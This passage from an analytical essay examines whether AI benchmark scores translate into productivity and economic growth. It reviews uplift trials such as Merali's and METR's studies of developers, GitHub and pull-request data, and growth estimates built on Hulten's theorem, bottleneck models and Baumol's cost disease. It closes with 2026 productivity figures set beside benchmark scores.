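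Price is a much shorter-lived obstacle for work on a computer. Boaz Barak, the computer scientist who wrote the Windows On Theory post about the "messiness tax", estimates that the cost of a given level of AI ability falls at least tenfold a year. At that rate, an AI that costs five times as much as a person would cost the same in about eight months. A benchmark that ignores price is therefore much more misleading about robots than about software, except when only the newest and most expensive models can do the work.

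### Is the discount constant?

All of these obstacles make models less useful than their scores suggest. If they do so by a constant factor, as Barak suggests, forecasters can still use the trend. When practical ability is a fraction c of measured ability, and measured ability doubles every d years, then practical ability trails by:

delay = d × log₂(1/c)

As long as c and d stay the same, the delay does too.

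Some of the evidence fits this account. GPT-5 has a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 26 minutes at 80%, but horizons at both levels have doubled at about the same rate. Horizons on visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those in METR's main series, but they have also grown about as fast, doubling roughly twice a year. At that pace, the gap amounts to a delay of about 2.7 to 3.3 years.

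These comparisons all set test results against other test results, while Barak is more concerned with how tests differ from real work. He doubts that messiness slows the trend, but he calls the question open and notes that the few field experiments have had mixed results.

Forecasts would be very different if the discount grew. If practical ability stays at one-eighth of measured ability and both double every six months, practical ability will reach today's measured level in eighteen months, as in the earlier example. If practical ability doubles only once a year, that will take three years, and by then practical ability will be one-sixty-fourth of measured ability.

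There is good reason to think the discount might grow. Companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this training has brought large gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction. Since benchmark designers also prefer checkable answers, their tests may mostly cover the work at which models are improving fastest.

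Financial incentives may widen the gap, since AI companies have more to gain from improving at software than at writing. Ho estimates that the United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median salary of $133,000, compared with 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), shows a similar contrast. Faisal reports that the length of task models can complete was still doubling every 3.6 months. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judgment may be improving more slowly, or it may be improving at the same rate but with a large, constant discount. We can't tell how fast it is improving from a score of zero at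 one date.

METR's study of software maintainers is more informative because it covers five models released at different times. The share of fixes that passed the automatic tests rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the share that maintainers would accept (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). The difference was reversed for one of the three projects. METR considers this only weak evidence that the gap is growing.

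Even a clear trend in percentage points would not settle the question. Suppose success follows the logistic curve from earlier, and practical ability is one unit below measured ability. A model that scores 12% on the test would succeed 5% of the time in practice, one that scores 50% would succeed 27% of the time, and one that scores 88% would succeed 73% of the time. The gap grows from 7 points to 23 and then shrinks to 15, even though the difference in ability stays at one unit.

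A better test would measure the delay directly. Researchers could give several generations of models a clean and a messy version of the same work, with the same tools and the same standard for success. They could then count the months between models reaching 50% on the clean version and reaching 50% on the messy one. If progress on the clean version neither sped up nor slowed down, a steady delay at several success levels would support a constant discount, and a lengthening delay would suggest a growing one.

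METR's 2025 paper is a starting point because it scores tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, including changing environments and results that a computer can't grade on its own. Ho's dated forecasts allow a smaller check, but they cover only three tasks, too few to establish a trend.

Even if the discount were constant, we couldn't use it alone to predict when AI will be able to do a whole job. Barak's rough calculation assumes that the share of an industry's tasks longer than a given time is inversely proportional to that time. Each doubling of AI's time horizon then halves the share of tasks it can't do. With a doubling every six months, AI would go from automating 50% of the tasks to 97% in two years.

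Barak calls this assumption extremely aggressive because it ignores how long adoption takes, and he notes that automation has historically been slow and steady. The calculation also treats task length as the only obstacle. Answering an email may take two minutes, but an AI with a one-month time horizon still can't do it properly if the answer depends on a conversation that nobody recorded.

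## Do better-scoring models make workers more productive?

A model that can't do a whole job may still help a person do it faster, because the person can supply missing context and correct mistakes. Researchers measure this help with uplift trials, which compare people using an AI model to people using a weaker model or none. Most trials only compare using a model to using none, which shows whether AI helps but not whether a higher-scoring model helps more.

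### Merali's trial of thirteen models

Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, made both comparisons in the December 2025 paper *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. He recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies. He randomly assigned each person one of 13 language models or no AI.

Each participant did a task from their own profession, such as analysing an experiment, evaluating suppliers' contracts or making slides. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average, and experienced professionals graded the results out of seven. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 for a grade of five or more, which gave them an incentive to work both quickly and well.

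Access to a model raised the average grade by 0.6 points. Merali reports that it also raised earnings per minute, excluding the bonus, by 81%. That percentage uses a baseline from a regression that adjusts for profession and task. The unadjusted average rose by 50%, from $0.98 to $1.47 a minute.

Average time fell by only about 6%, which could easily be chance. Average earnings per minute can rise much more because very fast workers pull up the average. If two people each take 25 minutes on a $15 task, they average $0.60 a minute. If one takes 10 minutes and the other takes 40, their average time is still 25 minutes, but they average $0.94 a minute.

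Merali related the time each person took to the month in which the model they used was released. Each year of model progress cut the time by about 8%. The p-value was about 0.04, meaning that if release dates made no difference, chance would produce a trend at least this strong about 4% of the time. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from 0.5% to 15%, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate.

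The calculation also includes the people without AI, treating them as if they had used a model from November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. This mixes the benefit of having AI with the benefit of having newer AI. If every model saved its users the same 15% of their time, the trend line would still slope downwards, because the slower group without AI is at the start of the timeline.

Merali's other comparison, which covers only people who had AI, is the cleaner test of whether stronger models save more time. It relates the time people took to their model's training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. Ten times as much compute reduced the time by an estimated 6.3%, but the result is inconclusive. The p-value was 0.31, and the data are compatible with anything from a 16% reduction to a 6% increase.

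AI helped much more with analysis and writing than with tasks that required several steps in other software. It raised earnings, including bonuses, by $1.58 a minute on the analytical tasks and $0.34 on the others, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. But participants could use the models only through a text chat with limited access to tools. Someone making a project timeline in a spreadsheet had to carry out the model's suggestions by hand, so the trial probably understates what AI agents could do.

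The trial gives weaker evidence that progress was slower on the tasks that needed tools. The time taken fell by 10.7% per year of model progress on the analytical tasks and by 4.8% on the others. After Merali adjusted for the participants' backgrounds, the two rates were almost the same, at about 10%.

The setting also limits how far the trial's results apply to ordinary jobs. Participants worked alone for less than an hour, while many corporate projects take days and involve colleagues. Merali tried to recruit suitable people, though. About 90% of applicants failed his screening, and 79% of those who passed had at least three years' experience.

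### Better answers without better work

For the analytical tasks, Merali also had experts grade 109 answers that 11 of the models produced on their own. The average grade rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in compute. The best models averaged more than six out of seven, compared with 3.5 for people working without AI.

The people who worked with the models scored about 4.3 on average, whichever model they used. They improved the results of weak models, which scored about 3.5 on their own, but worsened those of the strongest models, which scored between 5 and 6 on their own.

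This pattern is probably not just noise. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of tenfold compute on assisted work runs from a 0.3-point loss to a 0.3-point gain, which excludes the half-point gain in the models' own work. Grades for assisted work did rise with later model release dates, but that calculation again counts the people without AI as users of a November 2022 model.

Merali suggests that people settle for a fixed standard and lower the quality of a strong model's work towards their own level. Many could have doubled their pay by submitting the model's answer unchanged, but they may not have recognised how good it was. They may also have asked for help with only parts of the task, and so never seen an answer as good as the ones the experts graded.

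The result matters for GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index because all three grade work that models produce alone. On Merali's analytical tasks, such a test would have shown a gap of about two points between the weak and strong models, even though the people using them produced work of the same quality. It would therefore have underrated the weak models as assistants and overrated the strong ones.

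A score for a model's unaided work matters more when a firm plans to use that work unchanged. The economic value of a better model may therefore depend on whether firms hand over whole tasks or keep having employees rewrite the results. Merali cites Haupt and Brynjolfsson's proposal for "centaur evaluations", which would test people and AI working together.

Better models do sometimes improve the work of people who use them. In 2024, Merali published a similar trial with 300 professional translators, also called *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. They translated short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, using one of 13 models or none. With a model trained on ten times as much compute, they took 12.3% less time and their grades were a quarter of a point higher out of seven. Both results were very unlikely to be due to chance.

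A tenfold increase in compute cut the slower half of translators' time by 21.1%, compared with 4.9% for the faster half. Translators may be better at recognising a good translation than consultants are at recognising a good analysis, but neither trial tested this.

### Trials with software developers

AI has improved especially fast at writing software, so developers might benefit early. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, tested this with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. Because they defined the tasks beforehand, they could not appear more productive by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

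The developers mostly used the coding tool Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models of early 2025. They took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

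Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and already knew their projects very well. The projects were large and complex, and they relied on unwritten knowledge that the models lacked. The models were also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions. The researchers see the slowdown as some evidence that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in practice, but they think AI could still save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

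An earlier trial at Google had the opposite result. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 engineers the same complex task and found that AI cut their time by about 21%, though with a wide confidence interval. Google's AI tools dated from the summer of 2024, so the older AI appeared to help more. This is probably because the tasks and developers were different, so comparing trials from different years is a poor way to rank models.

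In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) had 57 developers do more than 800 tasks with newer tools. For the ten who had taken part in the first trial, AI now cut task time by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. The estimated reduction for the 47 new developers was 4%, and either result could be due to chance.

The results for the ten returning developers come closest to showing how better AI affected the same people. If AI went from making tasks take 19% longer to making them take 18% less time, the newer tools cut task time by about 31% compared with the older ones. But the 19% estimate covers all 16 original developers, and the ten who returned may not be typical of them.

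METR considers the new data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% said they had kept certain tasks out of the trial. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse. The true benefit is therefore likely larger than the estimates, but nobody knows by how much.

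Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's judgment. In spring 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI helped them. The median worker reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use it to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a day, but the chart may not matter much to the project.

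Even the lower figures may be too high. The workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time it was slowing down the developers in METR's first trial. METR's employees, who knew about that result, reported smaller gains than any other group.

### From code to finished software

Developers submit changes to a project's code as "pull requests", which other developers usually review. In June 2025, a software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

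The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This comparison links AI to a rise in output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the doubling happened across all developers at once, so the data can't show whether AI caused it. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and rose further as they used it more. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but this may be partly because productive developers use AI more.

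The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers did not meet the target merely by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. But reviewing became harder to keep up with, as the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled and the share that received written comments from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality but does not show how valuable the extra code was.

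In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked at later steps in getting software to users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code, and matched each one with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows how much output had risen 21–30 weeks after developers adopted AI autocomplete, which suggests code as they type, or AI agents that they supervise in real time.

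| Measure of output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Together, these tools and agents that work unsupervised raised the number of commits by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. AI may inflate the number of lines by writing wordy code, but this explains less of the difference between the growth in commits and in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gains at later stages to the human work each stage requires, such as reviewing changes, combining them and deciding when a product is ready.

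Their model combines the output of each stage with the human effort needed at the next. Suppose output at one stage is multiplied by G, while human effort at the next stage stays the same. With the values that best fit the autocomplete results, output at the next stage is multiplied by:

(0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied the lines of code by 3.28. By the formula, this should raise files by 54%, commits by 30%, pull requests by 19%, projects by 13% and releases by 9%, which is close to the actual gains. Even unlimited code would raise files by only 59% and releases by 9.4%. Agents raised releases by more than this; in the model, this is because they also help with the stages after writing code.

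Developers could ease the bottleneck by using the time they save on coding to review and test, which the formula leaves out. The data also cover only public projects. Developers may adopt a new tool just as they become busier, so Demirer and colleagues also studied developers who adopted Docker, a programming tool without AI. Those developers' commits rose by 23%, so busier periods might explain part of the gain from AI, but not most of the 109% from supervised agents.

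Producing more software does not necessarily lead people to use more of it. The number of new apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

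He et al. measured pull requests but not what came of them, so a similar loss could have occurred at the company they studied. A firm that doubles its pull requests has not necessarily doubled the number of features its customers use, let alone its sales.

### Evidence on order and size

| Study | Did it compare different models? | Who used AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Merali's 2025 trial | Yes, 13 models | Decided at random |
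| Merali's 2024 trial | Yes, 13 models | Decided at random |
| Becker and colleagues | No, AI against no AI | Decided at random for each task |
| Paradis and colleagues | No, AI against no AI | Decided at random |
| METR's follow-up | No, AI against no AI | Decided at random, but developers withheld tasks |
| He and colleagues | Indirectly, through new releases | Developers chose |
| Demirer and colleagues | Indirectly, through new releases | Developers chose |

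Merali's trials are the only ones that can properly test whether better models make people more productive. The translation trial supports this for both speed and quality. The 2025 trial is compatible with it for speed, but showed no sign that stronger models led to better analytical work. The 2025 trial had only about 24 AI users per model, which is enough to look for a trend but too few to rank two similar models.

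The two studies of new releases give different impressions. Demirer and colleagues found that developers who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, within three weeks of its launch saw their gain in commits rise sharply after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. Users of the 2022 autocomplete tool, whose underlying model did not change during the study, saw no such rise. This suggests that the better model caused the rise, though other improvements to Claude Code could have contributed.

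He and colleagues found no clear additional gain for AI users after any of three releases, including Opus 4.5. But they measured gains by comparing AI users with coworkers who did not use AI, and only 36 non-users remained after the last release. They would also have missed any benefit that reached both groups, such as better automatic reviews. Their result is too imprecise to count strongly against Demirer and colleagues' finding.

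None of these studies directly relates productivity to benchmark scores. Merali used release dates and training compute, which track scores only roughly. But a crude conversion is possible using the scale that Ho and colleagues built from benchmark results, on which the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. If a year of progress cuts task time by 8%, one unit cuts it by about 14%. In the earlier example, one unit was the step from a score of 27% to 50%.

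The confidence interval for the 8% figure puts this estimate between about 1% and 25%, and that range doesn't account for how Merali counted people without AI. The effect also depends on the work: a tenfold increase in compute saved translators about twice as much time as it saved the consultants, analysts and managers. Time saved on one stage is also a poor guide to finished output. In Demirer and colleagues' formula, doubling the code raises releases by 8%, and any further increase in code, however large, adds less than two percentage points.

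## How much does national output rise when AI does some tasks well?

Economists usually use a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978 to estimate how much AI's time savings add to national output. Using the same formula, they have estimated ten-year gains ranging from 0.7% to 20%.

### Hulten's theorem

Under Hulten's theorem, the rise in total factor productivity (TFP) is roughly the affected tasks' share of GDP times the fraction of their cost that AI saves:

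gain in TFP ≈ share of GDP × cost saving

Suppose bookkeeping makes up 2% of GDP and AI makes it 10% cheaper. The economy can then produce everything it did before with 0.2% fewer inputs. If it uses the freed inputs to produce more, output rises by about 0.2%. When AI affects several tasks, a forecaster can add their contributions together. The theorem behind this calculation applies to small changes in an economy where workers and equipment are already in their most productive uses. Under those conditions, the forecaster doesn't need to know how bookkeeping and other work depend on each other.

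Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to AI. His calculation multiplies four numbers:

- AI could help with tasks that make up 19.9% of GDP.
- Using it will be profitable for 23% of those tasks within ten years.
- It will cut labour costs on them by 27%.
- Labour accounts for 57% of what they cost.

AI therefore affects 4.6% of the economy (0.199 × 0.23) and cuts costs there by about 15% (0.27 × 0.57), which raises TFP by 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu's published estimate is 0.66%, because he uses a slightly smaller saving, about 14%. Either figure works out to about 0.07 percentage points a year. His forecast for output, 0.9–1.6%, is higher because it includes the extra investment that would follow.

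### Three estimates from one formula

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the formula and got 6.8%, or 0.68 percentage points a year. They object especially to the 23%, which comes from a study of which uses of computer vision would pay for themselves at current costs. Using it in a ten-year forecast assumes that AI won't get cheaper. If computing costs keep falling by 22% a year, about half of the exposed tasks would be worth automating within ten years.

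They also assume a larger saving of 40%, partly because they include a trial with programmers that Acemoglu left out as too narrow. Their biggest change is to exposure, which they put at 60% of tasks, and they assume that the share of GDP is similar. The gain could range from 0.07 points a year with the lowest inputs they consider reasonable to 1.24 points with the highest.

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali based a third estimate on his trial of thirteen models. He keeps Acemoglu's figures for exposure and labour's share, but assumes AI will be profitable on every exposed task because it costs so little to run. He starts from the 81% rise in earnings per minute in his trial and assumes better models will keep cutting task time by 8% a year. After five years, people with AI would be 1.813 / 0.92⁵ ≈ 2.75 times as productive as people without it, a gain of 175%. He uses this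 gain, from the midpoint of the decade, to represent the whole decade.

| | Exposed share | Profitable share | Gain on each task | Labour's share | Ten-year gain in TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 57% | 0.7% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% |
| Merali | 19.9% | 100% | 175% | 57% | 20% |

Merali's result is about 28 times Acemoglu's. The larger gain from existing models accounts for a factor of three. The remaining factor of nine comes from assuming that AI will be cheap enough to use on every exposed task and will keep improving.

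But Merali's 20% is too high even on his own assumptions. The formula requires a cost saving, and 175% is an increase in output per minute. Someone who is 2.75 times as productive needs 36% of the time, a saving of 64%. With that number, the formula gives about 7%. The mistake matters much less for small gains, since a 27% rise in productivity is a 21% saving. Merali's starting point is also doubtful, because average time in his trial fell by only about 6%. Starting from that figure would reduce the estimate to about 4%.

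Other estimates vary just as widely. *AI Economics* (2026) reports that Anthropic applied the same framework to data on real conversations with Claude and got 0.7–1.8 percentage points a year. But savings estimated from such conversations are much larger than those found in workplace studies. Korinek and colleagues cite an estimate that implies a saving of about 80% per task, but they assume 26–36% for mid-2026, based on field trials and leading firms. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a Penn Wharton projection of a total gain of just 1.5% by 2035 and an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4–1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth.

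None of the three calculations in the table uses a benchmark score. A work benchmark could help estimate which tasks AI can do and how much time it saves on them, but it can't show what share of GDP those tasks make up. A higher score should raise the forecast only if it changes one of the four inputs.

The formula also gives a one-time gain. Aghion and Bunel expect productivity growth to fall back once the whole economy has adopted AI, unless AI also speeds up the discovery of new ideas, which their estimate leaves out. They get similar numbers from past technologies. AI would add 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth if it matched electricity in 1920s Europe, and 0.8 if it matched digital technology in the United States around 2000.

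### When the changes are large

Hulten's formula works well for moderate changes. In one scenario for 2030, Korinek and colleagues assume that AI could affect 30% of the work people do, that firms use it for 40% of that work, and that it cuts the cost of the work it is used for by about 36%. The formula gives a TFP gain of 3.2%, while the exact solution of their model gives 2.9%. This difference of 0.3 percentage points is much smaller than the disagreements over the inputs.

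In this scenario, output rises considerably more than TFP because firms that automate work also invest in more computers and other capital. By 2030, GDP is 8.3% higher than it would be without AI.

The approximation becomes unreliable when AI makes a large share of tasks almost free. If half of all tasks cost nothing, the formula gives a gain of 50%. The actual gain could be much larger or smaller, depending on whether people can make good use of unlimited free work while work on the other half of tasks is still scarce.

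The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. If σ is 0.5 and a task becomes 10% cheaper relative to the rest, people use only about 5% more of it, so they spend less on it in total. When σ is below 1, tasks are complements, so doing more of one has limited use without more of the others.

Radiologists, for example, are more numerous and better paid now than in 2016, when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains this by noting that they do much more than read scans. Unlimited scan-reading by AI doesn't replace the rest of their work and may make it more valuable.

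### The bottleneck formula

A bottleneck task is one that AI doesn't speed up and that limits how much total output can rise. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model such limits with a standard formula for combining tasks, which for equally important tasks is:

Y = (Σ yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, yᵢ is the amount of task i, and Σ means adding up over all tasks. When σ is below 1, the exponent inside the brackets is negative, so the term for a task shrinks to zero as its amount becomes infinite. If AI makes a share s of the tasks free and unlimited, only 1 − s of the original sum is left. Output then rises at most by the factor:

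(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

This assumes that the people and machines doing the remaining tasks carry on as before. When σ is 0.5, the factor is 1/(1 − s), which is 1.25 if AI makes 20% of tasks free, 2 if it makes 50% free and 10 if it makes 90% free.

An AI limited to half of all tasks can therefore at most double output in this model. Doing those tasks a million times faster is hardly better than doing them a thousand times faster. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that Jones accepts that AI's abilities will keep growing very quickly but still expects only a modest addition to economic growth in the medium term.

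Jones and Tonetti find support for this view in US history. They calculate that private business would have had 87% less TFP growth by 2023 if it had automated no new tasks after 1950 but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. Growth therefore came mostly from using machines for more tasks rather than from improving them at the same tasks. The exact percentage is uncertain because the researchers asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks businesses had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". The calculation also assumes a low σ, so it isn't independent evidence that σ is low.

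### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol described the same problem through prices. Playing a Beethoven string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes as it did two hundred years ago. But musicians' pay has to keep up with wages in industries where productivity has risen, or fewer people would become musicians. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Because of this effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, an economy spends a growing share of its income on whatever it has not learned to produce more efficiently.

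Hulten's formula weights each task by its share of spending, so the cost disease reduces the weight of the tasks that AI improves. Suppose AI cuts the cost of tasks that make up 20% of spending by three quarters. If σ is 0.5, their share falls to about 11%. A further 1% saving on them then raises output by 0.11%, compared with 0.20% before their share fell. A forecast that keeps the original 20% will overestimate the value of later improvements.

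Something similar has already happened with computers. Jones shows that although they are everywhere, information technology has stayed below 5% of the value that the US economy produces, because prices fell so quickly. He also notes that a person with a desktop computer has about 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to calculate.

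In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones apply Baumol's idea to AI. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), they conclude that the sectors hardest to improve still limit growth, even if AI could in principle replace people in research. Karger and colleagues describe a shorter-term OECD forecast that raises the same concern. In its model, AI adds 0.25–0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, but sectors that make little use of AI may hold back the overall figure.

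### What an average score hides

Benchmarks usually report an average over many tasks, but output depends heavily on the tasks AI does worst. For example, two models might each help people with an equal number of writing and laboratory tasks. The first makes people five times as productive at everything, while the second makes them nine times as productive at writing but no faster in the laboratory. The average speed-up is fivefold in both cases. If σ is 0.5 and people keep dividing their time as before, the first model multiplies output by 5 and the second by only 1.8. Even if people moved their time to where it was most useful, the second model would multiply output by 2.25.

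The problem is worse when the benchmark leaves out the bottleneck. GDPval, for example, tests office work, so it can't show how much physical work will hold back the economy. Korinek and colleagues estimate that management, professional, sales and office jobs employ 62% of US workers, and that labour receives 60% of national income. Those jobs therefore account for about 37% of the cost of producing everything. If AI did all of this work perfectly and for free, output would rise by about 60% with σ at 0.5 and everything else unchanged. Output would roughly double if all the displaced workers took the remaining jobs and did them as well as existing workers. Either gain would be enormous by historical standards, but a forecaster could not assume that further improvements in office work would keep adding to it indefinitely.

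The bottleneck formula also implies that equal gains in coverage raise output more when more tasks are already covered. With σ at 0.5, raising the share of tasks that are free from 0% to 10% increases output by 11%. Going from 50% to 60% increases it by 25%, and going from 80% to 90% doubles it. A straight-line projection from the economic value of the early gains would therefore badly underestimate the value of later ones.

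The large late gains require AI to cover nearly all the work in the economy, so a benchmark score near 100% doesn't imply them. Suppose a benchmark represents a fifth of the economy's tasks, and its score is the share of those tasks that AI can do for free. If the score rises from 80% to 90%, coverage of the whole economy rises only from 16% to 18%, and output rises by about 2.4%. A saturated benchmark may cover only the work that was easiest to test.

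### Ways around the bottlenecks

The most important objection to the simple bottleneck formula is that people don't stay where they are. If AI takes over half of all tasks, the people and equipment that used to do them can help with the other half. When they can do the remaining work equally well, the maximum gain rises to:

(1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

The table compares the two cases for σ = 0.5 and σ = 0.2. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) attributes the value of 0.2 to Jones's work.

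| Share of tasks AI makes free | Inputs stay put, σ = 0.2 | Inputs move, σ = 0.2 | Inputs stay put, σ = 0.5 | Inputs move, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.06 | 1.32 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 2.38 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.78 | 17.8 | 10 | 100 |

If half of all tasks are free and σ is 0.2, output rises by 19% when inputs stay where they are and by 138% when they move to the bottlenecks. How quickly people can change jobs may therefore matter as much as σ. Korinek and colleagues analyse US data on unemployed people from office and professional jobs who found work in 2010–19. Only 19% moved into other kinds of jobs, with 28% of sales and office workers doing so and 10% of managers and professionals. In the most extreme scenario Korinek and colleagues consider, nearly one in five office and professional workers is unemployed by 2030. Unemployed accountants don't relieve a shortage of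 electricians, so the larger gains could take many years to arrive.

New tasks could also relieve bottlenecks. All three estimates from Hulten's formula treat the set of tasks as fixed, but AI may lead to products and jobs that don't exist yet. Korinek and colleagues cite earlier research finding that new tasks for people roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987, but appeared at about half its rate over the next thirty years. This helps explain why automation hasn't left people without work, but it doesn't show that new tasks remove bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti point out that when tasks are complements, adding a task that production cannot do without could even reduce output.

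New ways of doing an old task are more helpful. Farmers have tilled the soil by hand, with an ox and a plough, and with a tractor guided by satellite. Baumol's quartet still needs four players, but a recording lets millions of people hear them. If AI led to an equally good way around a current bottleneck, such as a simulation that replaced a slow experiment, the bottleneck formula would no longer apply to that task.

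The value of σ is also considerably uncertain. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which comes from an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and note that other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. If σ is above 1, tasks are substitutes and the ceiling disappears, because people can use the free tasks in place of the expensive ones. Merali's 20% would be correct if σ were 2, but his assumptions give a gain of just under 10% if σ is 0.5.

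Evidence from software suggests that σ is low. Demirer and colleagues fitted a formula with the same form as the one for tasks to the stages of software development, and got a σ of 0.25. But their σ describes how well extra code can make up for a lack of human effort at the next stage. An entire economy has more ways to adapt, especially over decades, because firms can redesign their products and customers can buy different things.

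These assumptions explain much of the disagreement between economists and AI companies. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes it largely to bottlenecks and cites Jones and Tonetti's projection that output will be only 4% higher by 2040. Bayesian Investor argues that this slow growth comes almost entirely from the low σ, which stops mattering once AI can also do the bottleneck tasks, and expects AI to be general enough to do them much sooner than the historical trend implies.

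On that trend, machines take over about 2% of the remaining tasks each year, so half of them would still be left after 34 years. At 10% a year, machines would take over half in less than seven years. Benchmarks could help distinguish these paths if they covered a representative sample of the economy's tasks, including physical ones, and recorded which ones AI still couldn't do at a competitive cost. How fast that list shrank would be more informative than the average score on the other tasks.

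## Have productivity and growth figures moved with the scores?

National statistics now cover four years of generative AI use, so economists can compare their estimates with the record. Test scores rose rapidly towards the end of that period. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, went from about 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months. The record on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8% to 74.2%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports the later score, which a model achieved using tools.

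AI also solved famous open problems. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November.

The US economy did well in the same period, but not unusually so. Output per hour outside farming rose 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The average since 1947 is 2.2%. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the same quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). It had also grown at about 4% in the second quarter of 2025.

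| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, best score | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% on a revised version (September 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, best score | 8% (early 2025) | 74.2% with tools (November 2026) |
| US GDP growth, annual rate | About 4% (second quarter of 2025) | 4.3% (third quarter of 2026) |
| US growth in output per hour | 2.2% a year (late 2022 to mid-2025) | 2.4% (year to the third quarter of 2026) |

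### Building AI and using it

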